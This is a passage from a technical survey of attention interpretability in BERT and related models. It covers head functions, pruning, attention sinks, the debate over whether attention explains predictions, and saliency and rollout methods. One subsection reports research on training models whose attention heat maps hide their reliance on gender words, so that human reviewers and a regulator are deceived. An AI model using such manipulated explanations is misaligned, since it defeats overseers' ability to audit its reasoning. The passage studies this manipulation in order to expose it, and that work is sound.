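Some of the missing structure may also be in the tokens these studies left out. Rogers and colleagues pointed out that the start marker's vector may hold part of the syntactic information, so attention between words might not show the full tree. They also cited Lin and colleagues, who found that attention weights only weakly indicated subject-verb agreement, even though BERT handles agreement well when it fills in blanks.

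### Recurring patterns

Most of what heads do is less interesting than finding objects. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks and looked at the grids as images. They identified five types:

- Vertical grids have stripes, because all tokens attend to the same few tokens, mainly the separators and the start marker.
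- Diagonal grids show attention to the previous or next token.
- Some grids combine vertical and diagonal stripes.
- Block grids show attention within each of two input sentences.
- Heterogeneous grids vary with the input and have no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 grids by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 of 0.86. It classified between 32% and 61% of grids as heterogeneous, depending on the task. They considered this an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. The true share could be higher, though. In head 8-10, objects attend to their verbs, but words that are not nouns attend mostly to the separator, so its grid may well look vertical rather than heterogeneous.

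Heads with simple attention patterns can also appear to track grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, and the candidates they found were diagonal heads, which attend mainly to neighbouring tokens. These pairs of words are often adjacent in English, so the heads may only be attending to neighbours.

### Removing heads

Clark and colleagues considered it an important finding that a head tracks a syntactic relation, even if the model doesn't always use that head. To learn which heads a network uses, researchers pruned (removed) some and measured how much performance fell.

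Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation networks, whose encoders had 48 heads in six layers. They scored each head with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the network's top prediction backwards and divides the credit among the parts that contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads got much higher scores than the rest. Many of these had a recognizable function:

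- Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads found a particular relation at least 10% more accurately than a positional baseline.
- One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a network trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon one.

To prune the encoder, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

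$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. During training the gates are random, with probabilities the network learns. In practice, nearly all the gates ended up fully open or fully closed.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned without further training. They multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, normally 1, and estimated the head's importance from how strongly the network's error $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in the switch:

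$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

They then set the switches to 0, starting with the least important heads. The table compares the results.

| Study | Network | Heads removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | English-Russian encoder, standard translation data | 38 of 48 | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues | English-Russian encoder, subtitles | 44 of 48 | 0.25 BLEU |
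| Michel and colleagues | English-French, whole network | about 20% | not noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT-base, judging whether one sentence follows from another | about 40% | not noticeable |

Beyond these levels, performance in Michel and colleagues' networks dropped sharply. Voita and colleagues could remove more heads partly because the remaining ones could adapt. Some positional heads, for example, began to track syntax as well. Another reason is that they pruned only the encoder in these tests, and the decoder's attention to the source text is much harder to prune. When Michel and colleagues left only one head in the last layer of that attention, the BLEU score fell from 36.05 by more than 13 points. In BERT, they could reduce any single layer to one head without a statistically significant loss.

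A head can be useful and still be removable, because other heads may do the same work. Of the 96 encoder heads in Michel and colleagues' translation network, only 8 made a significant difference when removed alone, and for 4 of those 8, removal improved the translations. Extra heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. Voita and colleagues trained a new network with the same few heads that had survived heavy pruning, and it scored 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned network and 29.6 for the full one. The practical benefit of pruning is modest, since removing half of BERT's heads made it at most 17.5% faster.

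Voita and colleagues' pruning removed the specialized heads last. With only 17 encoder heads left, the network trained on subtitles still had every function they had identified. This is good evidence that a translation network uses its syntactic heads, but the evidence for BERT is weaker. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that track semantic roles, for example by linking *agitated* to the person who is agitated. Disabling either head, by making all its attention weights equal, did not lower accuracy on any task. Disabling certain other heads or whole layers improved results by up to 3.2 points, although the largest gain was on the smallest dataset and could be partly due to chance. Rogers and colleagues cite later work that found most of the important heads in BERT were not even potentially interpretable.

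The interest in heads with identifiable functions continued with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which cites Clark's, Htut's and Voita's papers.

### Attention to separators

More than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to the separators. Clark and colleagues' inputs were mostly 128 tokens long and contained two separators, which together would receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. The start marker gets a lot of attention in earlier layers, as do periods and commas in the last layers.

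Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when the head's function doesn't apply, as a "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Head 8-10 fits this explanation, since words that are not nouns can't be objects. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because attention from the separators would then be spread over the passage, and more than 90% of it goes to the separators themselves. They also computed how much BERT's error responds to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the error.

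### Weighting attention by vector size

An attention weight of 0.7 on the separator doesn't look like doing nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how it can be. A head's output for position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector the head actually adds for token $j$, after its value matrix and output matrix. A large weight on a short vector adds little, so they measured each token's contribution by $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the weighted vector. The next table shows an invented case in which a head updates *sleep* in *old dogs sleep*.

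| Token | Attention weight | $f(x)$ | Length of $f(x)$ | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.05 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.20 |
| dogs | 0.15 | (6, 8) | 10 | 1.50 |
| sleep | 0.10 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.30 |
| separator | 0.70 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The separator has the largest weight, but *dogs* contributes more than four times as much to the output. The output is (1.41, 1.68), with a length of about 2.2. If the weight on the separator rose to 0.97 and each word got 0.01, the length would fall to about 0.6. Adding such a short output would hardly change the old vector for *sleep*, so the head would be close to a no-op.

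Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT-base, large attention weights on separators tended to go with short vectors $f(x)$. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Separators, the start marker and punctuation generally contributed little, as measured by $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$. BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with a word's rarity, compared with 0.06 for attention weight.

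The measure also gave better results in a German-to-English translation network. Word alignments read from the best layer's attention weights had an error rate of 29.8%. Using $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$ instead reduced it to 25.0%, which was better than one of two standard alignment programs. The measure is incomplete because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both count as large contributions. It also doesn't measure what later layers do with the output.

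### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023) found a similar pattern in left-to-right models such as Llama 2, where the first few tokens of a text get a large share of the attention, whatever those tokens are. They named these tokens attention sinks and showed that BERT's separator behaves like one. Their explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. In a left-to-right model, the first tokens can easily serve as sinks because every later token can attend to them.

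A sink can be essential even if it carries little information. To save memory, Xiao and colleagues let a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Without the sink, the softmax redistributes its large weight among the remaining tokens, whose vectors are not short. Clark and colleagues' sensitivity measure does not capture this effect because it is calculated for each weight separately.

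Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters. In small models they trained, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. In Llama 3, the first token gets large attention weights but has much shorter value vectors than other tokens, the same combination that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT. When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to add up to 1, models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks, which supports the softmax explanation.

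Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that resembles head 8-10. It attends sharply to the previous token if that is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the text, whose value vector is the shortest. They argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange, and that too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' representations too similar. When they changed one word of a prompt from *greatest* to *best*, the other tokens' representations changed much more if the marker was missing. Removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input, which may explain part of the difference. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, the marker receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt.

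Attention sinks form in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them to several components of that model, but other models that lack one or another of these components still have sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that arise mostly in middle layers and may last for only some of the later layers. In the translation model studied in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), sinks depend on the token rather than its position, and they are language tags and punctuation, much as in BERT.

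*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work on models that, like BERT, fill in masked tokens. Their attention sinks move or disappear as the model generates text, and blocking the strongest ones does little harm. The collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw in Llama 2 is therefore not a reliable guide to what BERT would lose without its separators.

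## The dispute over attention as explanation, 2019 to 2022

Researchers also used attention weights to explain single predictions. If a classifier rates a film review as negative, a heat map can colour each word by its attention weight, and readers tend to take the darkest words as the reasons for the rating. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that this is a mistake, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the case was unproven. By 2022 the literature was large enough for Bibal, Cardon and colleagues to review it in *Is Attention Explanation? An Introduction to the Debate*.

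Most of the dispute concerned small recurrent classifiers with a single layer of attention, not BERT. In these networks, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) computes a hidden state $h_t$ for each word, and attention combines the hidden states using weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1. For a choice between two classes, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

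where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each hidden state therefore contributes a single score $s_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

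"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The paper compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

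The table gives the average τ between attention weights and each measure on some of their datasets. Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest averages across the dataset's classes. The "simple encoder" processes each word separately, so its hidden states contain nothing about neighbouring words.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
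| hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| world or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| acute or chronic anemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
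| whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Many unimportant words ranked in more or less random order could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet these two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

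The high values for the simple encoder are partly built in. If $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, the gradient for that word is $\sigma'\,\alpha_t$ times the slope of $s_t$, so the attention weight is one of its factors. In a BiLSTM, changing one word affects all the hidden states, and the gradient becomes a sum over every position:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_j \alpha_j \, \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_t}$$

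A word can then matter a great deal through its neighbours' hidden states even if its own attention weight is close to zero.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test whether different attention weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

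They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that leave the prediction almost unchanged. In classification, they allowed a change of at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha'_t \ln\frac{\alpha'_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \alpha'_t}{2}$$

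The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they have no word in common. For a large share of texts, the search found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original weights was near this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized *waste* and the adversarial ones emphasized *was*, but the prediction was essentially the same. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

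An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a review consists of *what a waste*, and we move most of the attention from *waste* to *what*. The JSD between the original and new weights is 0.31. The last two columns give the predicted probability that the review is positive.

| Encoder | Scores for *what*, *a*, *waste* | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not mix words | 0, 0, −6 | 0.008 | 0.354 |
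| mixes words | −4, −4.5, −5 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

With the mixing encoder, every hidden state already contains the bad news, so it hardly matters which one gets the attention.

There were exceptions. When the network recognized diabetes in a hospital record, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive in such cases.

Jain and Wallace revised the paper after an online discussion that began with a blog post by Wiegreffe and Pinter. The revised version acknowledges that the network's own attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. It also says that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that it is subjective how strongly attention should correlate with them. The title did not change, but the paper's discussion section calls attention's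 ability to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with complex encoders.

### Erasing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They tested only whether attention weights rank the hidden states, not the input words, by their importance to the decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final stage of the classifier. Their datasets contained reviews and Yahoo Answers questions, sorted into five or ten classes.

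Removing the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports attention as an explanation. But the difference was often very small, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In networks that distribute attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84 to 90% of documents. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it, so this result counts less against attention than it seems to.

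Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of the weights by importance should need few removals. Removing the largest weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often many more than ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents.

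They also varied how far the encoder could mix words. With a recurrent encoder, which can spread information across the whole text, networks with word-level attention often kept their decision until most of the attention weights had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its closest neighbours, and sooner still without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked words at least as well as the gradient did. Much of the problem therefore comes from what the hidden states contain.

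A later experiment supports this. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that an LSTM's hidden states for one text are very similar to each other. When they trained networks to keep these states more varied, erasing the states with high attention changed the networks' decisions more easily.

### The reply and its four tests

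Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but rejected the inference from alternative weights. First, a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Second, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 scores can unsurprisingly give the same average.

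Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the classification tasks with BiLSTMs. The simplest was to train the network with uniform attention weights, so that every hidden state counted equally. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. They dropped the last two datasets because a task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

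To measure how much attention varies by chance, they next trained the same network from eight random starting points. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences (SST), but varied considerably on records of patients without diabetes. Because ordinary training runs already differ this much, Jain and Wallace's very different adversarial weights for such records are less impressive.

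For the third test, they built a simple network that processes each word separately and forced it to use attention weights from another model. If a BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network.

The last test was to train a complete adversary. For each text, the adversary should make the same prediction as a normal model but distribute its attention differently. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the normal model, its training minimizes

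$$\big|\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_b\big| - \lambda \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to making the attention different. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to work with one set of parameters for all texts.

The table gives F1 scores. The first four rows are for the simple network with different attention weights. The last row is the adversary's own score with the same setting of $\lambda$.

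| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the normal BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| The adversary itself | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

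The normal BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself, so they contain information about which words are useful. The adversary's weights were much worse than the normal ones on three of the four datasets, but there was no gap on the fourth, anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the dataset's high share of positive examples and to a handful of telling words that were hard for the adversary to avoid. The adversary's weights were also closer to the normal ones on this dataset.

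The diabetes result is less clear because the adversary itself scored below the normal model's 0.775. IMDb provides better evidence. There, the adversary matched the normal model's score, although their attention weights differed by an average JSD of 0.615. When the simple network used the adversary's weights, its score fell to 0.700.

This result also supports Jain and Wallace's concern. The adversary can put its attention on an uninformative word because the hidden state there contains information from other words. The simple network lacks that information, so it fails with the same weights. The adversary is a working classifier whose heat maps would mislead anyone who used them to find the important words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their results showed that attention is easy to manipulate, but found that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had made it look considerably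 easier than it is.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a company that wants to hide from a regulator that its model uses gender. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as *she* and *Mr.*, and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in F} \alpha_t\Big)$$

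$F$ contains the positions of the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. In each task, the forbidden words were useful or essential for high accuracy. In the sentiment task, for example, each input joined a sentence from a film review to an irrelevant one from Wikipedia, and the whole review sentence was forbidden. All numbers in the table are percentages.

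| Task and model | Accuracy without forbidden words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention to them | Manipulated accuracy | Manipulated attention to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon or physician, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| surgeon or physician, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| gender of a biography's subject, BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
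| sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |

In most cases, attention to the forbidden words almost disappeared with little or no loss of accuracy. The BiLSTM on the sentiment task was an exception.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models got around the penalty. BiLSTMs moved the information into neighbouring hidden states. In the gender task, the manipulated BiLSTM was still over 99% accurate when the researchers set the remaining attention to forbidden words to zero. A model without an encoder couldn't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the forbidden words, so a tiny attention weight was enough. BERT's separator tokens show the reverse pattern, with large weights on short vectors.

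They then showed three graduate students heat maps from the surgeon-or-physician models. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when attention was normal and 0% when it was manipulated. The students rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for the normal model and 2.67 for the manipulated one. A model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method also hid the influence of gender, but scored only 1.00 because it often put all its attention on one meaningless word. The sample was very small, though the students agreed almost perfectly.

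These weights come from a trained model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights inserted by hand doesn't apply. The experiment is strong evidence that a regulator can't rely on attention weights supplied by someone with a reason to cheat. It is weaker evidence about honestly trained models, because their training doesn't penalize attention to the words they rely on.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

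In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) thought that many researchers were confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

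Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They also argued that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the explanations had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

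Much of the disagreement over attention depended on whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision. By that definition, a second possible explanation doesn't refute the first, but people have to judge whether the explanations are plausible, and neither paper included such judgments. For faithful explanations, Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accepted Jain and Wallace's standard that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, its attention doesn't show how it gets from input to output.

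Jacovi and Goldberg also identified assumptions behind the tests of faithfulness:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary relies mostly on this.
- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg placed Jain and Wallace's alternative weights here.
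- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Erasure tests such as Serrano and Smith's depend on it.

They did not endorse these assumptions, and the model assumption is doubtful. Two sorting programs can return the same list for every input while using different methods. A faithful explanation should differ between them, so finding different attention in two models with the same predictions doesn't prove that attention is unfaithful. Pruthi and colleagues provide stronger evidence against attention because they knew which words their models needed.

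The two sides' experimental results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights in recurrent classifiers do not reliably rank the input words by importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are still far from arbitrary, and that weights inserted by hand are weak evidence of what a trained model does. Neither result determines whether a given heat map is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought a perfectly faithful explanation would probably never be found, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will fail on some inputs. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, instead of collecting counterexamples.

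Some evidence suggests that attention matters more for some tasks than for others. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues, who argued that it matters much less for classifying a single text than for tasks with two texts, such as translation. In Pruthi and colleagues' English-to-German system, reducing attention to the aligned source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered BLEU only from 24.4 to 23.7, but reducing it to 1.1% lowered BLEU to 20.6. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method did not produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, though the failure of one training method is only weak evidence that no such weights exist.

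### Saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova asked why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction would use attention when other methods, called saliency methods, were designed for this. They thought the debate had overlooked this obvious question. Jain and Wallace had already used some saliency methods to check attention.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to a change in a word's vector, from saliency, which is how much the actual vector contributed to the output. The gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input vector gives a measure of saliency. If the output is $5x$ and $x$ is 0, the sensitivity is 5 but the saliency is 0.

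This can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which would suggest that $x$ was irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points between a neutral input $b$ and the real one:

$$\text{saliency}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\Big)$$

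In the example, with $b = 0$ and many points, the average gradient is about 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. Other saliency methods delete words or trace the prediction backwards through the network, as Voita and colleagues did to score attention heads.

The main argument for saliency methods is that they usually cover the whole computation from input words to prediction. Attention weights describe one step in the middle, where each vector may already contain information from several words. Many saliency methods also need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so speed is not a good reason to prefer attention.

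Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that saliency methods have limits. Methods that delete a word to measure its effect create an unusual input, which may itself change the prediction. Some saliency methods have proved unreliable, and a list of word scores can't show how words interact. Their argument was about which tool suits the question, and they considered studying what attention does inside a model, as in the work on attention heads, a perfectly good research goal.

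### Attention weights in transformers

Transformers add two problems. Different attention weights can produce exactly the same output, and after the first layer, the vectors being weighted already mix information from several tokens.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the first point. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Suppose a head can only add vectors of one dimension, and the vectors for three tokens are 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2, and so do (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). In general, with $n$ tokens and a head of dimension $d_v$, the changes to the weights that leave both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged form a space of dimension at least

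$$n - d_v - 1$$

whenever this is positive. Softmax weights are always greater than zero, so there is normally room for a small change in any of these directions without making a weight negative. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent directions. Infinitely many sets of weights then give the same output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In the example, both sets of weights become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These sum to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative, so they are no longer shares of attention. When BERT is analyzed with effective attention, the peak in attention to separators in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' idea that this attention is a "no-op".

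The proof has the same limitation as Jain and Wallace's search, because it does not require that the head's queries and keys be able to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that requirement to its definition of identifiability. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, efficient attention, which is meant to be identifiable and to keep the weights a probability distribution.

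Brunner and colleagues also measured how much BERT mixes its tokens, using gradients from each layer's vectors back to the input. A token's own input contributed a median of 30.6% to its vector after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor for 30% of vectors, but a linear map could still recover the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. Attention to a vector in a high layer therefore also draws on much of the surrounding text, even though the vector still identifies its word.

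Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words. A layer adds its input to the output of its attention step, so they gave half of the weight to the token's old vector and half to attention. With $W_l$ the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, attention rollout multiplies the layers together:

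$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer network predicts from a start marker, and its only other token is *keys*. In layer 1, the marker's weight on *keys* is 0.9, and *keys* has a weight of 0.8 on itself. In layer 2, the marker's weight on *keys* is 0.1. The correction changes the two layer 1 weights to 0.45 and 0.9, and the marker's layer 2 weights become 0.95 on itself and 0.05 on *keys*. Rollout therefore gives *keys* 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.47, compared with its raw weight of 0.1 in the final layer.

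Attention flow treats the same corrected weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from the final vector to each input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the path through the marker carries 0.45 and the path through *keys* carries 0.05. The total is 0.50.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer on Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token to measure its importance and compared the result with the three versions of attention. The table gives average rank correlations.

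| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On this small model, both methods were much better than raw attention in the higher layers. But on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the correlations with gradients in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too low to be useful. Both methods also use only the attention weights, so they ignore the size of the vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues showed to be important. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes the evaluation for comparing the methods only with raw attention and not using a benchmark that defines importance independently of the model. Its method combines gradients with relevance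 scores traced back through the network.

Studies from 2023 to 2026 found attention sinks in newer models, which is another reason not to read raw weights as importance. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, a heat map of average weights would mostly highlight the marker at the beginning of the prompt. Sinks also affect translation, where attention seemed easiest to interpret, so a large weight on a punctuation mark doesn't necessarily mean that the mark helped determine the translated word.

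## What high probe accuracy shows, 2018 to 2026

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy depends on what it learns as well as on what the representation contains. Hewitt's article *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a network trained to classify a camera's pictures. Nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to classify them. From 2018 onwards, researchers looked for ways to tell how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the representation.

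### Networks with random weights

The simplest check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Conneau and colleagues had already found that encoders with random weights did surprisingly well, and Zhang and Bowman investigated why in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). They trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and on supertagging, in which 1,327 tags describe how a word combines with others. In *she was running the office*, the supertag of *running* specifies that the verb takes an object on its right and a subject on its left.

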